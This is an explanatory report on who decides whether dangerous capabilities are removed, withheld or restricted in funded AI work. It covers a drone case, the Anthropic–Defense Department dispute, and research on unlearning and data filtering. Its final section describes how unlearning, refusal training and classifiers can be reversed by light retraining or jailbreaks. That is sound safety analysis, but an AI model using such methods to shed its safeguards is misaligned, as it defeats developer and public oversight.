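# Withholding or removing dangerous capabilities during contracted AI development

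## What it means to remove, withhold or restrict a capability

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes build or deliver a system without a function that could serve as a weapon or do other grave harm, or they block the function once it exists. A company that does this to its own product, at its own expense, answers mainly to its customers and the law. That changes when someone else pays, such as a defence ministry that ordered the system, a research council that gave a grant or an agency that took out a licence. The payer may want the missing function, have a legal claim to it or not know that it is missing. People disagree about who should decide, and the disagreement is easy to confuse because they use "removal" for quite different acts.

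An invented example helps distinguish those acts. A public agency pays a company to build a vision system for search and rescue drones. The drones photograph a wide area, and the software searches the images for signs of a missing person. In *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Manzini (2023) see the greatest opportunity for computer vision in this wide-area phase, because rescuers would otherwise have to inspect many images by hand. But software that finds a person, keeps them in view and reports their position could also guide a weapon.

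The example is realistic. The STEADFAST project, which the Dutch Research Council partly funds, develops drone swarms that work with human operators, for armed forces and first responders. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) presents the ethical analysis that the project commissioned from its own team.

### The terms

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, glossary) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. A drone that recognises a truck from 50 metres in clear weather may fail to do so from 500 metres in haze, so a claim that it "can recognise vehicles" is incomplete without the distance and weather.

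A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could directly help cause grave harm, such as aiding weapon design, selecting targets or breaking into computers. Published lists vary. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes weapons development, cyber-offence, persuasion, political strategy and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. Neither list includes target selection, which is the capability at issue in the drone case.

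The Singapore document also distinguishes a system's capability from its propensity to use it, and states that estimating likely harm requires both. For a general-purpose model that may act on its own, estimating propensity is a serious research problem. For a narrow vision system, the likelihood of harm depends almost entirely on the people who have it, so an argument about the drone concerns capability and who has access.

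*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "dual use". In arms control and export control, the term means technology with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an official summary of European Union law, applies it to software and technology as well as goods. In wider debate, it means anything with a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary use that its makers did not intend. The rescue drone is dual use in both senses, and the term covers both here.

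The dual-use label is of limited help because it depends on more than the technology itself. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026), a study of Estonian research funding, treats dual use as relational, meaning that it depends on a technology's features, the organisation around it and the problem at hand. Longo goes further, describing dual use as a movement of capabilities and categories between settings. A flood-mapping system may later support border surveillance, and a classification made for rescue may become an indicator of threat, without any change to the model.

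If almost any useful vision system has military potential, we need a way to judge how close a system is to harmful use. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on weapons controls, proposes judging this by how much work the harmful use would still require. Under its definition, a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets is not weaponised, but a system should be flagged if a marginal modification would predictably lead to high-consequence misuse. The test sets no numerical threshold, but it suits this subject well because removing a capability adds to the work required for misuse.

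Removal means taking out the data, knowledge or component that a capability depends on, so that the system lacks the capability and anyone who wants it back has to rebuild it. Withholding means leaving an existing capability out of the version that a given customer, or the public, receives. The developer still has the capability and can choose to provide it at any time. One common form is managed access, in which vetted users get the full capability and everyone else gets a reduced version. Restriction means delivering the capability but blocking some uses with a technical safeguard or forbidding them in a contract, so the customer already has the capability in dispute.

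The distinction between removing, withholding and restricting a capability therefore matters for who decides. A funder who objects to a withheld capability can bargain with the developer for it, but after a removal there may be nothing to bargain for, and the model may need a new round of training. A developer who relies on a restriction has given up physical control, regardless of the contract's terms.

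These categories overlap in practice because some methods that look like removal work more like a block. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language models that never saw the relevant data from models that refuse to answer but still have the capability, and from models that went through "unlearning" (further training meant to erase knowledge), which a little more training can often reverse.

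### The parties and the legal forms

This report refers to four parties. The funder pays for the work. The developer trains the model and builds the software around it. The integrator combines the model with other components into a usable system; for the drone, this firm connects the vision software to an aircraft, a radio link and a ground station. The end user operates the finished system, in this case by flying the drone. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a defence ministry funds a system and then operates it, while an organisation that gives research grants may never use the system it funded.

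The end user is rarely a single person either. In Longo's illustrative scheme of responsibilities, the operator decides when to intervene, the mission commander is responsible for the objectives and has the authority to deploy, and the organisation is responsible for procedures and training.

The work takes one of four main legal forms, for which US law supplies the clearest definitions:

- Under a procurement contract, according to eCFR's *Subpart F—Definitions*, the online text of the Defense Department's rules on grants and agreements, the government's main purpose is to acquire property or services for its own direct benefit or use.
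- An other transaction agreement is a binding instrument for research, prototypes or follow-on production to which, as DAU's *Other Transactions*, a guide from the US defence acquisition university, explains, many procurement rules do not automatically apply.
- A grant transfers something of value to support a public purpose, and the U.S. Code (2021) requires agencies to use one when support, rather than purchase, is the principal aim.
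- A commercial licence gives the customer the use of an existing product, and FAR's *Computer software*, part of the general US procurement rules, directs agencies to accept the licence that the public customarily gets, so far as it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs.

### Four moments of decision

The first chance to decide whether a system should have a capability comes when its requirements are written. Under a procurement contract, the funder normally writes them because it is buying for its own use, though the developer can negotiate or decline the work. An other transaction agreement leaves more room for the two to shape the terms together. Under a grant, the applicant usually proposes the project and the funder accepts or rejects it. Under a commercial licence, the developer has specified the product before the customer licenses it.

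Small differences in wording matter when requirements are written. If the agency's requirement for the drone reads "detect persons and vehicles", the developer has to supply a vehicle detector, and classifying vehicles more finely would then take little more work. Longo recommends that requirements state what a system should detect and what its makers did not design it to capture, and gives this duty to developers, procurers and the people who write the test scenarios.

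During training or building, power shifts to the developer, whatever the legal form of the agreement. Its engineers choose the images, label them and decide which components to write. A US contracting officer can enter into, administer or terminate a contract, but does not work alongside the people labelling the images. A government funder can be more closely involved. Under US rules, the government expects to be substantially involved in the work under a cooperative agreement, but not under a grant.

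A developer can also leave something out at this point without anyone noticing. If the specification never mentioned armoured vehicles, a training set without them breaches nothing, and the customer may learn of the gap only by testing for it. A developer may also report in good faith that it removed a capability which the model still has. According to an update on safeguards in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of leading models struggle to make sure that they have found every instance of harmful material in very large datasets.

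At delivery, the developer decides what to include and the customer decides whether to accept it, so the contract usually settles any disagreement. The method of delivery matters as much as the contents, because it determines how much control the developer keeps. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can change what each customer receives from day to day. If it hands over the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, it cannot practically take them back. A drone that has to work in a valley without a signal will probably carry the weights on board.

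Contract terms determine who may lawfully add a missing capability. FAR's *Commercial computer software* requires US government contracts for commercial computer software, except those under one class of standing government-wide schedules, to address the government's rights to use, modify and distribute it. An agency with the right to modify the software can hire another firm to add what the developer left out, but without that right it may lack permission even if it has engineers who could do the work.

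After delivery, control passes to the end user. The developer keeps some control only through a right to terminate or through services the user still needs from it, such as hosting, updates and repairs. The user's control is itself divided. Longo, citing Ekelhof's analysis of military targeting, notes that no single actor has full control at any point between finding a target and assessing a strike, and that this was true before autonomous systems. A customer's promise about how it will use the drone therefore covers the conduct of many people, most of whom had no part in making the promise.

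### Four ways to keep the drone from becoming a weapon

Suppose the company wants its rescue system to stay a rescue system. It has at least four options.

| Choice | Kind of act | What it prevents | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never train the system to recognise military targets | Removal | Telling a tank or a launcher from other objects | The developer, or anyone with the weights, suitable images and some skill |
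| Leave the tracking module out of the delivered version | Withholding | Following a moving object from frame to frame | The developer, at once; an integrator who adds another tracker |
| Require an operator's confirmation | Restriction by a technical safeguard | Passing a position to another device automatically | Anyone who can change the software; an operator who approves everything |
| Forbid weapon use by contract | Restriction by a use clause, a term on what the customer may do | Weapon use by a customer who keeps its word | The end user, by breach; the contracting parties, by amendment |

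Leaving military targets out of the training data is the most thorough option against some uses, because a drone cannot pick out an air-defence launcher if it was never trained to recognise one. But a rescue drone must be able to find people, and a weapon aimed at people needs little more than that. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in language models, there may be no way to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. Armed forces are also the most likely to want the missing capability restored and can restore it most easily, since they tend to have plenty of pictures of military vehicles. By the standard of *The LLM Mirage*, a detector that already separates people and vehicles from the background seems closer to the threshold than a model that analyses crops.

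The tracking module links detections over time and predicts where a moving object will be next, which is necessary for a guided weapon but not for searching still photographs. Without the module, the system can still report where somebody was when the camera passed, but it can't help rescuers predict, for instance, where a swimmer drifting in a current will be. Because the company keeps the module, it might later supply it under a new owner, for a large enough order or during a war. An integrator could instead use publicly available tracking software. If the delivered version still has the connection for the module, restoring the function may be the sort of marginal modification that *The LLM Mirage* would flag.

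A confirmation step leaves every function in place but requires a person to approve before the system acts on a detection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists limits on autonomy, along with data curation and unlearning, among the ways to avoid hazardous capabilities. The drone's software would mark a figure on the screen but would not send the position anywhere until the operator agreed. This prevents a fully automatic chain from camera to weapon, but it does not stop an operator who intends the attack, and it may do little to guard against error by one who is tired or rushed.

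Longo's account of remote triage (deciding from the air which casualties need help first) shows how human approval can fail as a safeguard. The operator sees only a category and a confidence score, the log records the approval but not the uncertainty behind it, and the person nearest the machine gets blamed when something goes wrong. The same problem can arise in systems that have nothing to do with triage. Longo concludes that a human in the loop is not enough unless people can understand, contest and answer for what the system does.

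The contract term is the weakest physical barrier of the four, since the customer has a complete, working system. It binds only those who signed it, and a developer cannot object to a breach it never hears about. But unlike changes to the model, a contract can forbid a purpose. Training data and modules determine what the software can do, and tracking a person across a field is the same operation whether the aim is to send a medic or a missile. A contract can permit the rescue and prohibit the attack without reducing the system's performance for the rescue service.

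The company can use all four, and how much each helps depends on whom the company is worried about. A small armed group that steals the drone isn't bound by the contract, so against it the company relies mostly on the missing training and the missing tracker. A defence ministry with its own engineers could supply both by spending some time and money, so the company depends far more on the contract and on the ministry's willingness to honour it.

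## Three answers to the question of who should decide

A determined ministry can get round the drone company's precautions, but whether the ministry or the company should have the last word is a separate question. People who have argued about this publicly give three answers: the developer, the buyer within the limits of the law, or a legislature or independent reviewer whose rules apply to both.

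Much of the argument comes from one dispute in the United States. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, supplied them to the Defense Department (the Department of War, in the Trump administration's usage) on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a system for any legal purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems or contracts. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found for Anthropic on most of its claims but accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

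The department already had the model, so the dispute was over restriction rather than removal. The two sides disagreed about who could say no in a case that had not yet come up. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either forbidden use, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*, and Anthropic knew of nobody in government who had run into the limits.

### The developer decides

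Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the fullest public case for this view. He starts from the premise that the people who train and test a model see failures that a customer may not discover until they have consequences. In an email of 15 January 2026, which the court quotes, he told the department that his proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing how it runs operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) called today's leading systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

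On its own, this knowledge justifies a warning more readily than a refusal. Anthropic could share its test results and let officers decide whether to take the risk, as they must with any weapon that sometimes misfires. The court found that Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses Claude, so the company may know what kinds of mistakes the model makes but not whether a given operation could tolerate them.

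The argument from knowledge also fits the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Amodei objects to autonomous weapons largely because he thinks Claude would do the job badly. His main worry about surveillance is that Claude would do it well, although he also told the department that a model used for surveillance might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

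To justify refusing rather than only warning, Amodei needs the claim that a supplier who can foresee a grave harm shares the blame for it. In his statement, he said that Anthropic "will not knowingly provide a product" that puts American soldiers and civilians at risk. In an interview the next day, he gave the examples of a system that shoots a civilian or fires on its own side (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

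Amodei worries about deliberate misuse as well as accidents. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he points out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. An army of autonomous drones would have no such limits. He thinks a democratic government could turn one on its own citizens, and his main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". If he is right, it is hard to describe whoever supplies such an army as merely filling an order, because the supplier removes the chance that soldiers will disobey, a safeguard that no statute created.

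Foreseeability is a loose standard, though, because a firm that sells a general-purpose model can foresee almost any misuse of it. Amodei limits his claim by objecting to only a few uses. He told CBS News that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of what the department wanted to do. But the argument itself sets no limit, so another developer could use it to refuse many more uses.

Amodei also argues that legality is a poor guide while the technology is advancing faster than the law. He gives the example that US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. This mattered less when nobody could read all the records, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. He adds that the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution,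 and that AI could then transcribe and interpret the recordings. The law had little reason to forbid either practice when it was not much use to anyone.

One answer is that Congress knows about data purchases and has not banned them. Amodei himself notes that the practice has drawn opposition from both parties. Congress may have chosen to allow it, in which case a company that treats the lack of a ban as an oversight is replacing Congress's policy with its own. The CBS interviewer raised the related concern that if AI keeps advancing at this pace, the law will never catch up and a temporary exception will become permanent. Amodei replied that there is "only catching up once", because the issues are few. That is plausible for data purchases, where he can name the loophole, but less convincing as a general forecast, because in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects further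 serious risks to arrive soon.

Amodei separately argued to CBS News that Anthropic is a private company and "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want." A customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Here the developer claims authority only over its own product, and Amodei accepts in his statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

How far this freedom settles the question depends on whether the customer has another supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Claude was until recently the only AI model the department had authorised for classified settings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". It did, but some of them still had to prepare their systems for classified work. A refusal by the only working supplier puts far more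 pressure on the buyer than a refusal by one of several. In response, Amodei offered to continue service for as long as a handover took.

The right to decline is also strongest before a company signs a contract. Amodei could say that the two uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the department. If the drone company had contracted to deliver a tracker, refusing would break a promise. The company could no longer cite its freedom not to sell one, and would have to show that the tracker was unsafe or that delivering it would mean sharing in a serious wrong.

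The CBS interviewer asked Amodei about Boeing, which builds military aircraft but does not tell the military what to do with them. Amodei replied that a general has "a pretty good understanding" of how an aircraft works, whereas AI is new and changes very fast. This distinction is reasonable, but it weakens as officers learn how models fail. The developer's special knowledge then matters less, and its position becomes more like Boeing's.

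A harder problem comes from Amodei's own essay, which lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power. He writes that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". One can fairly ask why the head of such a company should set limits on a state that has both. He can answer that declining to supply a power is different from wielding it. This seems right for a company that walks away, but less clearly so for one that stays inside the military's systems and keeps a say over their use. Amodei, the leading advocate of the developer's claim, also presents it as temporary. He told CBS News that setting these limits is Congress's job in the long run, and that companies have to "draw a line in the sand" until Congress acts.

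### The buyer decides, within the law

One argument for letting the buyer decide is that elected governments are accountable to voters. Leamer (2026), who runs an AI advocacy group called Build American AI, wrote in the *Washington Times* of elected leaders: "They answer to voters. Private contractors do not." Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports a constitutional version of the argument from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own conditions would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

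Some defence suppliers agree. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, said the government should tell him whom he can and cannot sell to (Fortune, 2026). He argued that any other position moves towards "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". He also backed the blacklisting of Anthropic and would have reacted more forcefully himself, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Luckey has a commercial interest in good relations with the department, but that does not make his argument wrong.

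Taken literally, his principle would not let a company turn down a lawful government customer. Michael asked for less when he spoke to reporters in February. He called Anthropic a national champion and hoped it would drop its restrictions and stay, much as Google had returned to military work after withdrawing in 2018 from Project Maven, a military AI programme.

Michael said that the department wants guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications". In the department's view, the important limits already exist, since federal law prevents mass surveillance of Americans and internal policies restrict fully autonomous weapons. Michael still refused to write these limits into a contract because, he said, the United States must prepare for what China is doing and the department will never promise a company in writing not to defend itself. He did offer to acknowledge the existing laws and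 policies in writing, but Anthropic said the offer came with wording that let the department ignore them.

The argument about keeping up with China is a serious one for autonomous weapons, and Amodei partly accepts it because he thinks democracies may one day need them. It does not justify surveillance of Americans, which does not help the country keep up with an adversary. An internal policy on weapons is a weaker limit than a statute because the department that wrote it can rewrite it.

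Michael's most practical argument is that commanders need tools that do not refuse. He traced this worry to January 2026, when US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Anthropic later asked Palantir, a contractor that supplies Claude to the department, whether the operation had used it. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael said on a podcast that the question made him wonder what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left people at risk.

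SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports other scenarios he gave in the same podcast. In one, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, and a human operator may not be able to make out the target. In another, a laser shoots down drones on its own while the soldiers on a base sleep. He said Anthropic offered an exception for each case he raised, but he decided exceptions could not work because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

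Michael's argument has force even if one shares Anthropic's two worries. An officer who has to ask a supplier about each new situation does not fully control the weapon, and an answer that takes longer than 90 seconds is useless. But Michael assumes that a use restriction can stop a system in the middle of an operation, and the court's findings count against this for the models in question. The government version of Claude had a safeguard that scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and no back door into deployed systems. If the department had broken the terms, the software would probably have kept running during a legal dispute.

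Models do refuse requests when the restriction is built into them. According to the court, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government and other firms to allow suitable use. Michael's fear is therefore reasonable for some ways of limiting a model but not others, and a contract term that nobody can enforce remotely is the least likely to make a model fail when a soldier needs it.

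Michael also raised the possibility that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it fail. The government later conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this is an argument against relying on any one company. Michael drew the same conclusion, saying he wanted all the leading suppliers, on the same terms, for redundancy.

Hegseth objected on principle. He wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" in a post that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quoted, and he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei told investors, "We don't see ourselves as having an operational role", according to a recording that CBS News obtained (*Anthropic CEO*).

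The two sides may be describing the same terms differently. A veto blocks a particular decision, while a contract term rules out a class of uses in advance, so whoever accepts it knows the limits. The difference shrinks when it is unclear whether a new use is ruled out and the supplier claims the right to decide. In that case, Hegseth's charge fairly describes the supplier's power, though not its motive.

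Critics in Congress accept the appeal to democracy but use it against the department. In a letter of 27 February, Rep. Whitesides warned Hegseth that his reported ultimatum risked "sidestepping Congress's oversight" (Office of Rep. Whitesides, 2026). The demand for "any lawful use" came from a memorandum Hegseth issued in January, not from a statute. The argument that it is undemocratic for a company to add to what Congress has passed therefore also counts, at least to some extent, against one department settling the matter by memo.

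A defender of the department can answer that a buyer needs no new statute to choose its contract terms, and that voters can punish a president for a bad military decision but have no comparable power over Amodei. This is a good answer for most uses of force, but it works less well for surveillance. The essay describes a government using AI to find everyone who disagrees with it, and a government able to do that could weaken the public accountability that was supposed to justify trusting it.

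### OpenAI's middle course

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. It accepted lawful use as the standard but said it would keep technical control over the safeguards. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026), a *Lawfare* article, lists the controls OpenAI says it kept: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls access and monitoring, staff with security clearances stay involved, and the company can update the classifiers that screen the model's use for forbidden activity. OpenAI calls these controls its "safety stack". It defers to the department on military judgement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

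Tillipman is sceptical of the agreement as a whole but thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection, because a technical control can block a harmful use when someone attempts it. A contractor who uses a disputes process may wait months or years for a result.

On this point, the two companies' positions are almost the reverse of their reputations. Anthropic claimed a contractual right to forbid two uses but had no technical means of stopping them. OpenAI let the government interpret the limits but, if its own description is accurate, kept the technical means of blocking a use. An officer worried about a refusal during an operation would seem to have more reason to worry about a classifier that OpenAI can update than about Anthropic's usage policy. Tillipman nevertheless thinks the department accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the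 model during an operation. That can only be right if OpenAI's safety stack never blocks a use the department considers lawful. She notes that the agreement's disclosed terms don't settle which side prevails if it does.

In his memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, which suggests how the department would like to resolve the question. Altman hoped that good enough models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the department whatever it wanted. On those terms, a safeguard lasts only while the customer prefers OpenAI's model enough to tolerate the safeguard.

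Some OpenAI staff thought the company had moved too fast. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman also conceded that the deal had been rushed.

### A legislature or an independent reviewer sets the limits

If the problem is too little deliberation, neither a better company nor a better-behaved department will solve it. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the United States has slipped into "regulation by contract", in which private agreements settle matters that belong in public law. Her reasons, which have little to do with which side was right about Claude, are that a limit one developer wins does not apply to the next, the public may never see the full contract,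 and the parties can change it quickly. OpenAI amended its terms within days, after a public backlash, and Altman announced the amendments on X.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a similar complaint that the terms for using American AI in war were being set "by some men in a room, with no democratic input". Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. The government interprets the law that is meant to restrain it, and a company that sets its own limits can change them when the next contract depends on it.

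A statute would also help with Altman's difficulty. If the law forbids the government from using AI in a certain way, a supplier who refuses to support that use loses nothing to a rival who would have agreed. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, used the dispute to call for "strong, binding AI governance mechanisms for national security contexts" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). In the version his office published, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), he accuses the department of wanting to ignore AI governance altogether.

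Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects a role for Congress. Amodei says setting the limits is Congress's job. Michael's complaint is that a company went beyond what Congress has passed, and Leamer wants the debate to take place in Congress, the executive branch and the public square. They disagree about what should happen where Congress has not acted. Michael thinks the department may do whatever Congress has not forbidden, while Amodei thinks a few uses should wait because Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible.

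Legislators can ban a use, but they can't inspect a training set or judge whether a particular detector is too close to a weapon. An independent reviewer might be able to do both. Amodei's later essay proposes one such system of review, based on the US aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would test the largest AI models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the release of any that failed. He wants that power confined to those four risks and protected against political favouritism, and writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

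That testing scheme would not settle the drone case or the dispute over Claude, because none of the four risks covers target selection or surveillance. Amodei addresses those issues separately in the essay, asking Congress to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and to end the bulk purchase of Americans' data. He also suggests that a legal review panel or the courts might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, which would give neither the supplier nor the commander the final say.

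Publicly funded research offers an older version of the same idea. US policy gives special review to "dual-use research of concern", its term for life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. An early reviewer can ask for a change before anyone has built the dangerous capability, when it is easiest to leave out. It also matters whom the reviewer answers to. An in-house team like STEADFAST's presumably knows the work well but has less freedom to condemn it than an outsider would.

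The usual objection to relying on a legislature is that it is slow, and Amodei makes this objection at length. In the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, lawmakers had apparently contributed only a letter by 27 February, in which four senators urged the two sides to extend their talks. The letter arrived as the talks were about to end. But Amodei also thinks that a statute written in 2023 or 2024 might well have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to write rules for.

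Tillipman's argument faces another objection, which her article does not fully answer. She says contract terms fail because the government is the first, and often the only, interpreter of them when it acts. The same would be true of a statute, at least during a secret operation, because no judge would be involved when an officer decides that a use is lawful. A statute still has advantages, since it applies whichever supplier holds the contract, and a company eager for its next award cannot bargain it away.

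The third view lacks an answer for the period before a law is passed. The drone company has to choose its training images this month, and the ministry has to decide whether to accept the software. If no legislature or reviewer has settled the question by then, the company or the ministry will decide it anyway, and the argument returns to the positions of Amodei and Michael.

### The facts on which the answers depend

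Some of this disagreement concerns values, such as how far to trust an elected government and how much blame a supplier carries for what its customer does, and evidence is unlikely to end it. But each position also depends on claims about how models, contracts and institutions behave. Five of them matter most:

1. Does removal last? If nobody can cheaply put a capability back, the developer's choice during training may settle the matter for years, whatever the contract says. If a customer with the weights can restore it after a little more training, the developer has bought only a delay.

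2. Do contract terms bind a government? Anthropic's two restrictions were worth fighting for only if a written promise changes what officials do. If Tillipman is right that remedies generally arrive too late, a developer who wants to prevent a use has to rely on removal or on technical control.

3. Do restrictions make a system unreliable? Michael's case for the buyer is strong if safeguards often block legitimate military work and developers can't tune them to stop doing so. It is much weaker if the restriction exists only on paper, as it did for the government version of Claude.

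4. Do reviewers change projects? A review that leads engineers to drop or redesign a feature gives the third view some practical content. If reviewers approve nearly everything that reaches them, the real decision stays with the funder and the developer.

5. Does refusal change what gets built? Michael says that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms that Anthropic rejected. If a customer can always get the same capability from the next supplier, refusing may keep a developer from sharing the blame while doing little for the people at risk. The case for refusing improves if it delays a system, makes it more expensive or leads other developers to set limits of their own.

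## Whether a capability can be removed from a model and stay removed

How long a removal lasts depends largely on when the developer makes it. A large language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. Once it is in service, other software can check users' messages and its replies. Developers have tried to remove capabilities at each of these stages. The main experiments use language models and treat biology or medicine as the unwanted subject, so they apply to the rescue drone only by analogy.

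### Four methods and what each leaves in the model

Pretraining filtering happens earliest. The developer chooses a subject the model should not learn, then trains a classifier, a small model, on examples of texts that concern the subject and texts that do not. The classifier scores every document in the training collection by how likely it is to concern the subject. The developer deletes the documents above a chosen score and trains the large model from scratch on the rest. The large model then has the unwanted knowledge only where the filter missed a document or the remaining text implies the missing facts. But it can still learn new subjects, so someone can teach it the removed one afterwards.

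To make a finished model unlearn something, the developer picks one set of texts for it to forget and another for it to retain. Further training then disrupts the model's internal processing of the first set while keeping its processing of the second steady. On an ordinary test, the model appears to have lost the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers make a model unlearn a body of facts, retrain it on some of them and then question it about the others. Retraining on one fact should not teach the model a different one, so if the others also return, the model had never lost them. The paper cites an evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which leading unlearning methods showed recovery rates above 88%.

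*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a case in which as few as ten training examples, none related to the forgotten subject, restored most of the hazardous capabilities a model had unlearned. It also reports that some unlearned models give worse answers to harmless questions that contain words from the forgotten material.

Refusal training uses examples and rewards to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes such training as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain. Users sometimes get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt that draws out an answer the model should refuse, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

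Developers can also leave the model unchanged and run separate classifiers alongside it. One classifier scores the request, another may score the answer, and the system blocks the exchange or sends it elsewhere if a score is too high. This protection depends on the developer running the model, because a customer with the weights can run it without the classifiers. Some classifiers, like the one on the government version of Claude, only score requests and do not block them.

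Of the four, only filtering counts as removal, which matters for models already on sale. The second International AI Safety Report notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If those safeguards are refusals and classifiers, a customer who receives the weights also receives any dangerous capability the safeguards were meant to block.

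### How much retraining a filtered model resists

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering against a longer attack than earlier studies had used. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to keep out facts that are harmless in themselves but close to those a maker of biological weapons would need. They used a public set of multiple-choice questions to measure how much of this knowledge each model had.

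Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of technical terms that another language model had drawn up from about 24,000 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks, which cleared more than 90% of the collection using almost no computing power. In the second stage, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples judged the documents that the word list had flagged. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The researchers also built a stricter version that skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the collection.

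The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when shown all the choices together, perhaps because a model can often eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still resisted relearning it. The best post-training safeguards had failed more than ten times sooner. Those safeguards also failed when the retraining used only ordinary encyclopaedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. An integrator might well remove such a safeguard unintentionally, for example by adapting a model to a customer's documents.

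The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not much. Someone who can retrain a model for that long can probably continue for longer. They expect attackers to be limited by data instead. The papers and questions they used cost another team over $200,000 to assemble, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to get. This is a good reason to think that filtering holds up against a small group with no expertise, but it doesn't apply to the armed forces in the drone case, because they already have the pictures.

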